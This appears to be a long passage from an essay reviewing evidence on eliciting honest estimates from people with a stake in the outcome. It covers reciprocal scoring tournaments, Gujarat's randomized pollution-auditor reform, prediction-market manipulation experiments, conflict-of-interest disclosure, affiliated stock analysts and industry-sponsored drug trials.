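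Some errors were in degrees and others in dollars, so Karger and colleagues put them on a common scale before averaging them. For each question, they squared the distance between a participant's best estimate and the outcome, subtracted the control group's average squared error, and divided by the control group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its errors varied. They then averaged each participant's ten results and standardised those averages in the same way. A score of zero matches the control group's average, and lower scores are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very inaccurate forecasts raise its average.

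| Group | People | Median error, best estimates | Median error, all five figures | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The Brier and reciprocal groups did almost equally well on best estimates. If the scoring method made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear 40% of the time (p = 0.40). The reciprocal group clearly beat the control group (p = 0.001).

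This doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. The groups' means were −0.18 for Brier scoring and −0.12 for reciprocal scoring. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.07 in favour of reciprocal scoring to 0.19 against it, and 0.19 is about equal to the Brier group's advantage over the control group.

The choice of forecasters mattered more than the scoring. Reciprocal scoring moved the median participant about a third of the way from the control group to the superforecasters. Some of the remaining gap may come from effort, since the superforecasters spent three times as long on the survey.

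When Karger and colleagues scored all five figures, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). The measure they used can't show which group judged the unlikely extremes better, though, and those matter most for existential risk. It adds up the squared distances between each of the five figures and the outcome, so a forecaster does best by giving the same value for all five, however uncertain she is. The Brier group typically gave a narrower range than the reciprocal group on eight of the ten questions and a similar one on the other two. The measure would have favoured those narrower ranges even if the group's confidence was unjustified.

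Lehmann objects that the experiment didn't really test reciprocal scoring, because participants had to predict the estimates of a panel that was not trying to predict theirs. He considers it closer to proxy scoring, in which a good estimate stands in for the truth. The panel's members were competing to predict the actual outcomes, so they had a reason to be accurate whatever anyone else said. Two teams forecasting extinction would have no such reason except their own concern for the truth.

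The organisers also told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Participants may have followed this advice without thinking about the panel. Lehmann describes an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which telling people that honesty would be rewarded made their ratings of online content more accurate than a proper scoring rule did. The Brier group received similar advice, so the comparison between the two scored groups is fair. But the organisers told the control group to answer as if chatting with friends, so its worse results may be due to the instructions as well as the lack of a prize.

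The reciprocal group doesn't seem to have known much about what the panel would say. The group's median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000 and far from the superforecasters' 75,000. Participants probably made their own best guess and hoped that the panel would agree. The foundation's eight biosecurity experts know each other's opinions well, so they could predict those opinions instead of giving their own best guesses.

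The participants, recruited on Prolific, had no stake in answers such as how hot Central Park would be, so the organisers mainly had to overcome a lack of effort. The sewage team has plenty of reasons to work hard on its estimate, but the foundation worries that it also has a reason to exaggerate. The experiment therefore shows that reciprocal scoring can make indifferent people more accurate, but it didn't test whether the method can keep people with a stake from exaggerating.

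### Two teams estimate the effects of COVID-19 policies

For the tournament, held in August 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with strong records. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 as things stood, and how many would die if the government immediately implemented any one of 11 policies or either of two bundles of policies. They also forecast deaths in 2021, but only for three single policies and the two bundles. They worked alone for four days, then discussed the questions within their teams for the rest of the fortnight. The organisers used reciprocal scoring to set each forecaster's bonus.

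The paper's appendix gives the median estimate of how many deaths each policy would prevent in 2020. It also gives the median forecast of total deaths under each policy. Subtracting that forecast from the baseline of 285,000 gives a second estimate of the deaths prevented.

| Policy | Median estimate of deaths prevented | Baseline median minus policy median |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term bundle (mask mandate, free masks, stay-at-home order) | 48,000 | 48,812 |
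| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | 35,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 | 23,900 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 | 30,000 |
| Long-term bundle (closed schools, vaccine prize, contact tracing) | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Making and posting free masks | 16,500 | 25,000 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | 18,200 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 | 20,000 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 | 18,746 |
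| Closing universities | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | 18,300 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | 15,000 |

The two columns differ because the median of people's differences need not equal the difference between their medians. The choice of column affects estimates of lives saved per unit of cost. In the second column, a mask mandate saves almost 50% more lives than in the first, and the vaccine prize goes from useless to as effective as closing universities.

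The forecasters took account of how policies interact. Their median estimate for the short-term bundle was 48,000 lives saved, compared with 64,750 if the separate effects of its three parts are added together. The ranking of policies also depends heavily on the period covered. A vaccine prize could hardly save anyone by December 2020, and the median estimate for 2021 was about 5,500 lives saved. An existential-risk tournament that asked only about the next few years would similarly undervalue research that takes longer to have an effect.

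The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method produces stable estimates. But some of the agreement follows from logic alone, since a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people also bans gatherings of more than 50, and a bundle should normally save at least as many lives as any of its parts. The organisers also paid the teams to agree. They had no comparison teams without reciprocal scoring, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement the scoring produced.

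Only the baseline forecasts could be checked against actual deaths, and they were much too low. The United States reported just under 379,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. The median forecast was about 94,000 too low, an error nearly twice the estimated effect of the best bundle. For 2021, the median forecast was 110,000 deaths and the median forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. If a policy prevents a fixed share of the deaths still to come, correcting the 2020 baseline would raise its estimated benefit by at least a third. The policies might still be ranked correctly, but a funder willing to pay up to a fixed amount per life saved would have rejected some that were worth the money.

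Since no one can check the estimated effects directly, Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later studies of similar policies. A study of 114 European regions, which one of the tournament's organisers co-wrote, found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools. The forecasters had said much the same. They had also ranked contact tracing near the bottom, and other studies found little evidence that it reduced deaths.

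The stay-at-home order is the main exception. The forecasters ranked it as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for it. Karger and colleagues note that the tournament's version was stricter than most orders issued by American states, which may explain the difference. Still, a government using the forecasts to choose just one policy would have chosen this one. Karger and colleagues did not register their analysis of the tournament in advance, and it is hard to separate a past policy's effects from the conditions that led to it, so both the matches and the mismatch should be given little weight.

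### What the forecasters were trying to predict

Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, compares reciprocal scoring to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which people win by picking the faces that other entrants will pick. He argues that the method rewards predicting mainstream opinion among forecasters instead of reality, and proposes two alternatives. The usual reply, given in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021), is that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

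Karger and colleagues used an anonymous survey to ask the tournament's forecasters whether they had always reported their exact beliefs. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had. The other seven said they had sometimes deviated from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven respondents said one reason was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Five thought they could spot patterns in how forecasters would answer, four expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

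By their own account, most of the forecasters were honest, but more than a third sometimes did what Sempere describes, even though nobody in the tournament stood to gain from a policy and the organisers had chosen people with a record of accuracy. If a forecaster raised or lowered all her answers by 15%, her ranking of the policies would stay the same. But if she changed only some of them, the change could easily exceed a policy's whole effect, because 15% of 285,000 deaths is about 43,000.

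### Whether predicting people goes with predicting events

Reciprocal scoring would be useful even without changing anyone's behaviour if it could identify good forecasters before outcomes were known. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) say that an organiser with enough resources should start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. They then look for other ways to find skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve or the organiser can't wait.

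In a talk, Himmelstein (2021) considered two measures that need only a crowd's forecast: the squared distance between a person's forecast and the crowd's, and the Brier penalty the person should expect if the crowd is right. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 10% chance. Counting both possible outcomes, a forecast of 20% has a distance of 0.02 and an expected penalty of 0.20, while a forecast of 10% has a distance of zero and an expected penalty of 0.18. The two forecasts differ by 0.02 on either measure, so both measures rank forecasters identically on a shared set of questions.

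People who do well on such measures often do predict events well. According to *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, small groups, and even single forecasters, chosen for their closeness to others' judgments went on to forecast almost as accurately as much larger crowds. Lehmann describes a 2023 study in which Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock scored forecasts on settled questions against outcomes and those on open questions against the crowd's forecasts. In data from two past tournaments, the combined score predicted which forecasters would be accurate better than results on the settled questions alone. It helped most when forecasters had short records. But the crowd-based part was barely informative in one tournament and extremely informative in the other, and Lehmann says the study doesn't explain why.

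He also points out a limit of tests that apply peer scores to old forecasts. The forecasters in such data were usually trying to predict events, so their answers can't show what they would have done if paid to match each other. The approach also assumes that the crowd is roughly right. Superforecasters and domain experts disagree about the chance that AI causes human extinction, so each group would pick out the people who share its view.

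### Later tests of paying people by their peers

Lehmann reviews other experiments on whether peer-based payments make people more accurate or more careful. The result closest to existential risk comes from a 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues. Scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts produced significantly more accurate judgments than asking without scoring, and worked about as well as the Brier score. This is encouraging because proper scores give only weak incentives when probabilities are tiny, but the study doesn't show what happens when forecasters stand to gain from a higher estimate.

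Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) measured effort more directly. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of marbles the experimenter had chosen, and could do an unpaid task to see a marble from that box. People who bet on what their peers would say did more of these tasks than people who received no reward for accuracy, though fewer than people who bet on the box itself. The extra information made their guesses more accurate. Payments based on peers' answers can therefore motivate people to do research, which would help if the foundation's experts were inclined to answer from memory.

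Lehmann nevertheless thinks it is too early to recommend any of these methods for policy, because the evidence is thin and participants often don't understand how the payments work. He reviews no experiments on reciprocal scoring itself beyond the two from 2021. He also describes a 2014 experiment that shows how peer payments can backfire. Gao and colleagues had people play a simple game many times. Each player received a private signal and earned money according to how their report compared with other players' reports. The players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth, while people paid a flat fee reported their signals more honestly. Coordinating was unusually easy in this game because players could see exactly what each combination of reports would pay. Telling the truth also took no effort, so there was no work for the payments to encourage.

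## Experiments in which reporters gain from misleading

The players in that game earned more by lying because of how the organisers scored them, whereas an adviser with a stake gains from the decision itself. To learn what keeps such an adviser honest, researchers need a setting where a false report benefits the reporter if somebody believes it. Economists and psychologists have studied several such settings, though none concerns existential risk. The reporters were pollution auditors, traders in prediction markets, and people advising a stranger on how much money was in a jar.

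### Auditors who work for the factory

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must file an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The state's High Court, which set up the system in 1996, added safeguards. For example, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their licence. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A factory could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

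Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile works. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could neither shop for a lenient one nor dismiss a strict one.
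- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900). This covered the cost of real measurements and left a small profit. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees.
- They had engineering colleges re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew about the 20% chance, but the visits were unannounced and usually came within a couple of weeks.
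- In the second year, they tied the fee to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured some of the factories under the old system, and the auditors of those factories did not know that this could happen. The auditors had reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that were legal but not suspiciously good.

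Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the legal limit under the old system was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in the colleges' measurements. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Auditors' readings for particles still clustered below the limit more than the colleges' did, so some false reporting remained.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, which makes it unlikely that the new one simply attracted more honest people. A given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the colleges' readings from the firm's own, found a difference in the same direction but is less certain (p = 0.12). This suggests that the same people will report differently if their incentives change,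 which is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on experts with a poor record of candour.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share that met the legal limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues explain this by saying that accurate reports mattered only to factories that the regulator was likely to punish. The regulator threatened to close or cut off more than 70% of factories that exceeded a limit tenfold, but fewer than 10% of those that exceeded it by less than half. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few factories under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

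The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory under the new system got all of them and there were too few factories to test each change alone. There is some indirect evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered. When it began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at factories under the new system, relative to the others and to the earlier trend. Something else could have caused the jump, but the timing fits. There is weaker evidence that checks matter on their own. When the colleges had recently re-measured one of a firm's factories under the old system, the firm's reports on such factories became more accurate, presumably because it had realised that a check was possible.

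Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the changes would work well on their own. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business even when some of their reports failed a check. And an auditor assigned at random to a job that pays less than the cost of measuring has little choice but to guess.

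The difference in pay between the most and least accurate auditors was only about $350 per audit, whereas an accuracy bonus for the expert on the influenza stockpile would have had to be millions of dollars to outweigh her $50,000 stake. The small difference was enough for the auditors, probably because random assignment and central payment had already removed most of their stake, much as Boutilier's compensation would.

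A foundation could copy the first two changes by choosing and paying an independent assessor for the sewage network, instead of relying on the team that wants to run it. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and they had no reason to care about a factory except as a customer. The foundation has eight experts, three of whom would run the network. The others may hope to work with those three later or may have believed in the idea for years, and changing who pays for the estimate removes neither motive.

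The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors. In a small field where specialists review one another's work, that danger would arise much sooner.

### Traders who are paid to move the price

A prediction market relies on opposing traders rather than on someone sent to check. Anyone who thinks the price is too high can make money by betting against it, so a trader who pushes it up for reasons other than making money on the trade gives everyone else a chance to profit.

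In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave half the traders in a laboratory market a bonus that rose with the price. These traders offered more than the others, but the traders without a bonus allowed for this by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade. The final prices were no less accurate than in markets without such bonuses.

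*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) gives a theoretical reason why manipulators may even improve accuracy. In its model, a manipulator wants the price to be close to some target, which the other traders don't know exactly. The average target has no effect on the price, because the other traders expect it and allow for it. If everyone expects the sewage team to push the price up by 5 points, they treat 5 points of any rise as the team's doing. Uncertainty about the target does affect the price, but it also lets well-informed traders make more money by correcting mistakes. More people then have reason to become well informed, and the average price can end up more accurate than without the manipulator.

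Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found the opposite in their own laboratory. Manipulators with plenty of money and no aim except to mislead destroyed the information in the market's prices and misled the people using those prices to make forecasts. The offers to buy and sell that nobody had yet accepted were still informative, so a careful observer could have learned something from those offers instead of the price.

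The results most likely differed because some manipulators were prepared to lose more than others. A trader who wants both a bonus and a trading profit will stop pushing the price when doing so becomes expensive, while one who cares only about the price will continue until the money runs out. If the sewage team could win a $5 million grant by raising the price in a market where most people bet $20, it would be much closer to the second kind of trader.

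Manipulation can also do harm without moving the price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants played managers who could base a decision on market prices. When the market included manipulators, the managers underused the information still in the prices. Suspecting manipulation led them to worse decisions even when there was none. A foundation that published a market price for its measures might therefore have to prevent manipulation and also convince its own board that the price had not been manipulated.

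### Markets that also decide

Decision markets give traders another reason to mislead, because a trader may earn more if the decision-maker picks the wrong option. Wang and Pfeiffer explain that, in theory, honest forecasting requires a lottery that gives every option some chance of being chosen. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested how often people mislead when there is no lottery, and whether a lottery helps.

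Their participants, recruited on the online labour platform Mechanical Turk, traded in two markets at once. Each market forecast the chance of drawing a black ball from one of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black, and the participants knew which. A computer played the decision-maker, whose aim was to draw a black ball without knowing what the urns contained. The computer drew from one urn and cancelled all trades in the other urn's market.

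Suppose the price for the better urn is already about right, while the price for the worse urn is far too low. As in the example of solar and wind power, a trader is paid for correcting the worse urn's price only if she also pushes the better urn's price below it, so that the computer draws from the worse urn. On average, such manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty. To make sure people could see the opportunity, the researchers displayed the expected payment in each market and admitted only people who passed a test on the rules, which excluded nearly half of the applicants.

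In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone against an automated market maker. In rounds where manipulation paid, the combined pricing error in the two markets was about 6 points higher when the decision depended on the prices than when it didn't, compared with a baseline of about 33 points. Over all rounds, the worse urn ended with the higher price 22% of the time when the computer always followed the market, and 17% of the time when it drew from both urns regardless of the prices. Traders did manipulate prices, but much less often than the theory of purely selfish traders predicts.

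When the computer chose by a lottery that favored but did not always choose the urn with the higher price, the pricing errors were just as large, and the computer drew from the worse urn 40% of the time. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker does better to follow the market. But their lottery was very noisy. With the same prices, a computer that followed the market 99% of the time would have chosen the worse urn in only about 22% of cases, so the experiment is weak evidence against lotteries that rarely overrule the market.

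In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, so anyone who pushed down the price of the better urn risked the other trader pushing it back up and taking the profit. Teschner and colleagues report that this eliminated manipulation. A rival may well help, but the experiment was too small to show that one rival is enough. In rounds where manipulation paid, the estimated effect on the pricing error was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −10 and +9. That range includes the 6-point effect they had found among lone traders.

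The rivals in this experiment also knew exactly how many black balls each urn held, and no rival of the sewage team could claim comparable knowledge about extinction. The traders also gained from a wrong decision only through their trades. *Collective Intelligence in Market-Based Social Decision Making* (Gimpel and Teschner, 2013) reports an earlier experiment in which some people had a stake in the decision itself. Those people did manipulate the market, and the decisions became worse. The result is preliminary because the study was still in progress when this was reported, but its participants were in a position much more like that of the foundation's experts.

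### Pushing prices in live markets

Laboratory markets last minutes and usually involve students or online workers. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tried to move prices in 817 real markets on Manifold, a website where about 10,000 active users were betting on topics including politics, war, sport and artificial intelligence. In each market, the researchers chose at random whether to buy enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points, buy enough "no" shares to lower it by 5, or do nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

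After 60 days, prices were still higher where Rasooly and Rozzi had bet "yes", and lower where they had bet "no", than they would otherwise have been. Other traders undid part of the change, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. Rasooly and Rozzi had chosen enough markets to detect a gap between the two groups that had shrunk from 10 points at the start to 3 after a week. Prices moved back much less than they had expected, so fewer markets would have been enough.

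Manifold users traded in a currency that they could turn into donations to charity but not into cash. The researchers therefore repeated the test in a newer type of market, with a currency that users could exchange one to one for dollars. The results were similar.

Their theoretical model helps explain why other traders don't fully correct the price. In one simulation, 11 traders' estimates of an event's probability are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The price is stable at 50% until an outsider pushes it to 55%. This makes "yes" shares more expensive and "no" shares cheaper, so every trader who adjusts buys fewer "yes" shares or more "no" shares, which lowers the price. But the traders are cautious and have limited money, so each will bet only so much. The price stops falling at about 53%, so only 40% of the outsider's push is reversed.

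Traders may also take the new price as evidence. A trader who put the probability at 50%, and who gives the market price a weight of 20%, will put it at 51% after the price jumps to 55%. The more weight traders give to the price, the less of the push they reverse, and if they rely on it completely, they reverse none of it. In the model, prices recover better when there are more traders and when the traders initially agreed with each other.

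The experiment largely confirmed this. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more activity, or a matching question on Metaculus, another forecasting website. The Metaculus forecast gave traders a reason to think the Manifold price was wrong. Horse-race betting markets are even harder to manipulate. In a study published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that bettors who watch races regularly may broadly agree on what the odds should be, and these bettors also learn the result very soon.

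A market on how far the sewage network would lower extinction risk would have none of these protections. It would attract few informed traders, and they would disagree widely, have no independent estimate to compare with the price, and be unable to collect any winnings for decades. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that would not resolve by the end of 2025 because such markets are less typical of other platforms, but they acknowledge that very long-run markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

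Pushing the price was also very cheap. The researchers excluded any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than $2. A manipulator's expected loss is smaller than the amount spent, because the money buys shares. Suppose an automated market maker uses the simplest version of Manifold's pricing formula and holds 1,000 "yes" shares and 1,000 "no" shares, each worth $1 if it wins. Raising the price from 50% to 55% costs about $106 and buys 201 "yes" shares. If the true probability is 50%, those shares are worth about $100.50 on average, so the manipulator expects to lose about $5.

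If nobody traded against the manipulator, the market maker would have to start with about 10 million shares of each kind before her expected loss outweighed a $50,000 stake. Opponents can raise her cost by forcing her to buy repeatedly, but only if they notice the manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi think the effects of their bets may have lasted because a 5-point change still left a plausible price, whereas a much bigger one might have looked wrong. A manipulator could presumably exploit this by moving the price a little at a time, though they did not test it.

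### Advisers who admit their stake

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure can make matters worse. With disclosure, the adviser states what she stands to gain so that the listener can take it into account, which is a much simpler remedy than a market or an audit.

Researchers asked students to guess the value of coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from another student who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told only some of the guessers when their adviser gained from a high guess.

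Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know how they were paid, and about $24 when the guesser did. The guessers' own estimates averaged about $14, $17 and $18 respectively. Guessers who knew about the payment discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but this didn't offset the $4 increase in the advisers' suggestions. Disclosure therefore left the guessers with less money and the advisers with more.

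Cain, Loewenstein and Moore give two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. An adviser who expects the listener to subtract something will add something first, which is the same reasoning that makes precise numbers worthless in Crawford and Sobel's model. The adviser may also feel morally entitled to exaggerate once the listener has had fair warning. The listener in Crawford and Sobel's model anticipates the exaggeration, whereas the listener in the experiment knew which way the advice leaned but underestimated how far.

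In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers reported further experiments in which disclosure backfired. They also found that it helped to show people unbiased advice next to the biased advice. A listener who knows only that an adviser has a stake can't tell how many dollars to subtract, but a second figure gives her some idea.

Other researchers have found disclosure less harmful. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) stated their result in their paper's title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Many who would have had to disclose one avoided it, and their advice improved. Disclosure seems to work best when it discourages people from acquiring a stake, and worst when they can't get rid of one they already have.

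Most of the foundation's experts can't give up their stakes. The three who would run the sewage network could withdraw from the bidding, but the campaigner can't undo years of public argument, and none of the eight can easily change fields. The foundation already knows about most of these stakes, so a formal declaration would tell it little and might mainly make the experts feel freer to argue their case. If the foundation does require declarations, the 2011 result suggests putting an estimate from someone without a stake next to each expert's figure.

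### What the remedies need in order to work

These experiments used different tasks and measures of error, so their effect sizes can't show which remedy is strongest, but they do show what each remedy depends on. Disclosure is the least demanding remedy for the foundation but relies most on its judgment, because somebody still has to decide how much to subtract. Opponents can make that correction instead, provided that they know enough to recognise a slanted figure and gain enough from correcting it. Both conditions held in the 2006 laboratory market, where the slant disappeared. They held less well on Manifold, where part of the slant lasted for two months.

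Changing who pays the assessors doesn't require a shrewd listener or a well-informed rival. Of the four remedies, it is the easiest to apply to existential risk, because the foundation can choose and pay its own assessors even if nobody ever learns the true answer. The same change could be made for outside evaluators whom an AI laboratory now selects and pays. But the Gujarat experiment tested the change only in combination with checks, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would have achieved much alone.

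The checks are the hardest part to copy. An auditor in Gujarat made many reports, and the colleges might re-measure any of them. If the colleges picked readings independently, an auditor who invented figures at five factories had a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked. An expert gives only one estimate of how the sewage network would affect humanity's survival, so the foundation has no series of reports to sample.

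More importantly, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spot with the same methods, typically 10 days after the auditor. Pollution varies from day to day, but a large and consistent gap between the two sets of readings was good evidence that the auditors were inventing theirs. The foundation can arrange similar checks on the network's costs or detection rate. It can't measure the probability of extinction with or without the network, so there it can only ask for a second opinion. Honest people differed tenfold on such questions in the 2022 tournament, so a gap between two opinions would not show that either was slanted. And if the foundation paid its assessors to keep the gap small, they would have a reason to predict each other's answers, which reciprocal scoring already rewards.

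## Records from finance, medicine and public works

In some fields, unlike existential risk, estimates can eventually be checked against what happened. Companies publish their earnings, and builders finish railways and add up the cost. Researchers have used such records to compare reports from people with a stake against the outcome, or against reports from people with less at stake. A gap doesn't prove that the stake caused it, because people with a stake may also know different things, work on different projects or have their projects chosen for different reasons.

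### Analysts whose banks do business with the company

Investment banks employ analysts who publish recommendations on companies, from "strong buy" to "strong sell", and forecasts of each company's earnings per share. The same bank may also earn fees as an underwriter, handling a company's sale of new shares. Researchers call an analyst affiliated if the bank recently underwrote shares for the company the analyst covers. An affiliated analyst who criticises the company may lose the bank a client.

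Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, compared affiliated and unaffiliated analysts of about 2,500 companies between 1994 and 2002. On a scale from 1 for "strong sell" to 5 for "strong buy", affiliated analysts' recommendations averaged 4.02 and unaffiliated analysts' averaged 3.77. Part of that gap comes from the companies, since those that have just sold shares may have better prospects. Among recent sellers only, the unaffiliated average was 3.87, which reduces the gap from 0.25 to 0.15. Affiliated analysts also waited 68 days longer than the others before downgrading a company, but only 8 days longer before upgrading one.

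Affiliated analysts' enthusiasm could be honest, because analysts may choose to cover companies they like, and their banks may seek business from companies the analysts already admire. To test this, Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared each analyst's recommendation with the same analyst's earnings forecast. Someone who sincerely expects a company to do well should be optimistic in both. But among affiliated analysts, those who made the most favourable recommendations also made the lowest forecasts relative to other analysts (p = 0.03, one-sided). Unaffiliated analysts showed no such pattern. The difference remained among analysts who were affiliated with some of their companies and not with others, much as Gujarat's audit firms reported differently under different rules.

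Malmendier and Shanthikumar attribute the low forecasts to the wishes of company managers, who like favourable recommendations but also like to announce earnings that beat the forecast. A generous recommendation does the analyst little harm with large investors, who allow for the slant, while small investors tend to take it literally.

These data partly support the idea that people slant their advice but keep their checkable numbers honest. For companies that had recently sold shares, 56% of affiliated analysts' recommendations were above the average of other analysts' recommendations, compared with 48% of unaffiliated analysts' recommendations. For earnings forecasts, the figure was 47% in both groups. But once Malmendier and Shanthikumar allowed for when analysts made their forecasts, affiliated forecasts were significantly lower, and they were no more accurate despite the bank's closer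 contact with the company. There is also weak evidence that affiliated analysts were more likely to set their last forecast before an announcement too low. Checking a number against the outcome seems to limit the slant without removing it, and the slant can run in the opposite direction from the advice.

The foundation could create the same problem by accident. If it were impressed whenever a trial of the sewage network beat the team's forecast, the team would have a reason to predict a low detection rate while recommending the network warmly. A proper scoring rule would discourage this, but analysts' employers apparently do not. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, find that analysts who combine high recommendations with low forecasts become less accurate, but are more likely to stay at their firm or avoid demotion.

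The gap of 0.15 probably understates the effect of interest, because unaffiliated analysts have stakes too. Their employers may earn commissions when customers trade, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite one study that attributes inflated recommendations to trading commissions and finds no such effect from underwriting. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's own estimates of how many individual analysts slant their advice are hard to interpret, because they count any difference above zero as distortion, and random error would therefore place many honest analysts in the count. By one measure, 82% of affiliated and 76% of unaffiliated observations showed distortion, and by another, 51% and 52% did.

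### Drug trials that manufacturers pay for

Unlike analysts, whose forecasts don't affect a company's earnings, drug manufacturers can help design the trials that produce the evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, combines 75 papers published up to 2015. Each compared drug or medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with those that had other sponsors.

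Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Allowing for sampling error, the first ratio could plausibly lie between 1.17 and 1.37 and the second between 1.19 and 1.51. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for findings that the product worked and low for overall conclusions. There were too few papers to tell whether sponsorship affected findings about harmful side effects.

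Careless methods don't explain the gap. Sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at concealing who was getting which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other explanations the reviewers suggest, including how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and chooses which results to report.

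A manufacturer can exaggerate a drug's benefit without reporting a false number. Suppose a new drug and an old one each help 60% of patients at full dose, but the old one helps only 45% at half dose. A manufacturer that tests its new drug at full dose against the old one at half dose can truthfully report an advantage of 15 percentage points. Or suppose a manufacturer runs many trials of a drug that does nothing, and the measured benefits scatter around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If it publishes only the trials that favour the drug, the average published benefit will be about 4 points. A reader could inspect every published trial and find nothing wrong, because the bias comes from leaving out the other trials.

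Manufacturers may also get better results because they test better drugs. If they drop weak drugs early and pay for large trials of only the promising ones, sponsored trials will be more favourable even without bias. Cochrane's comparison can't rule this out, since nobody assigned sponsors to drugs at random. But better drugs wouldn't explain why Cochrane also found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often than independent studies' did. The ratio was 0.83, so if 90 out of 100 independent studies reached conclusions that matched their results, only about 75 out of 100 sponsored ones would. This figure is based on six papers, and the true ratio could be as high as 0.98.

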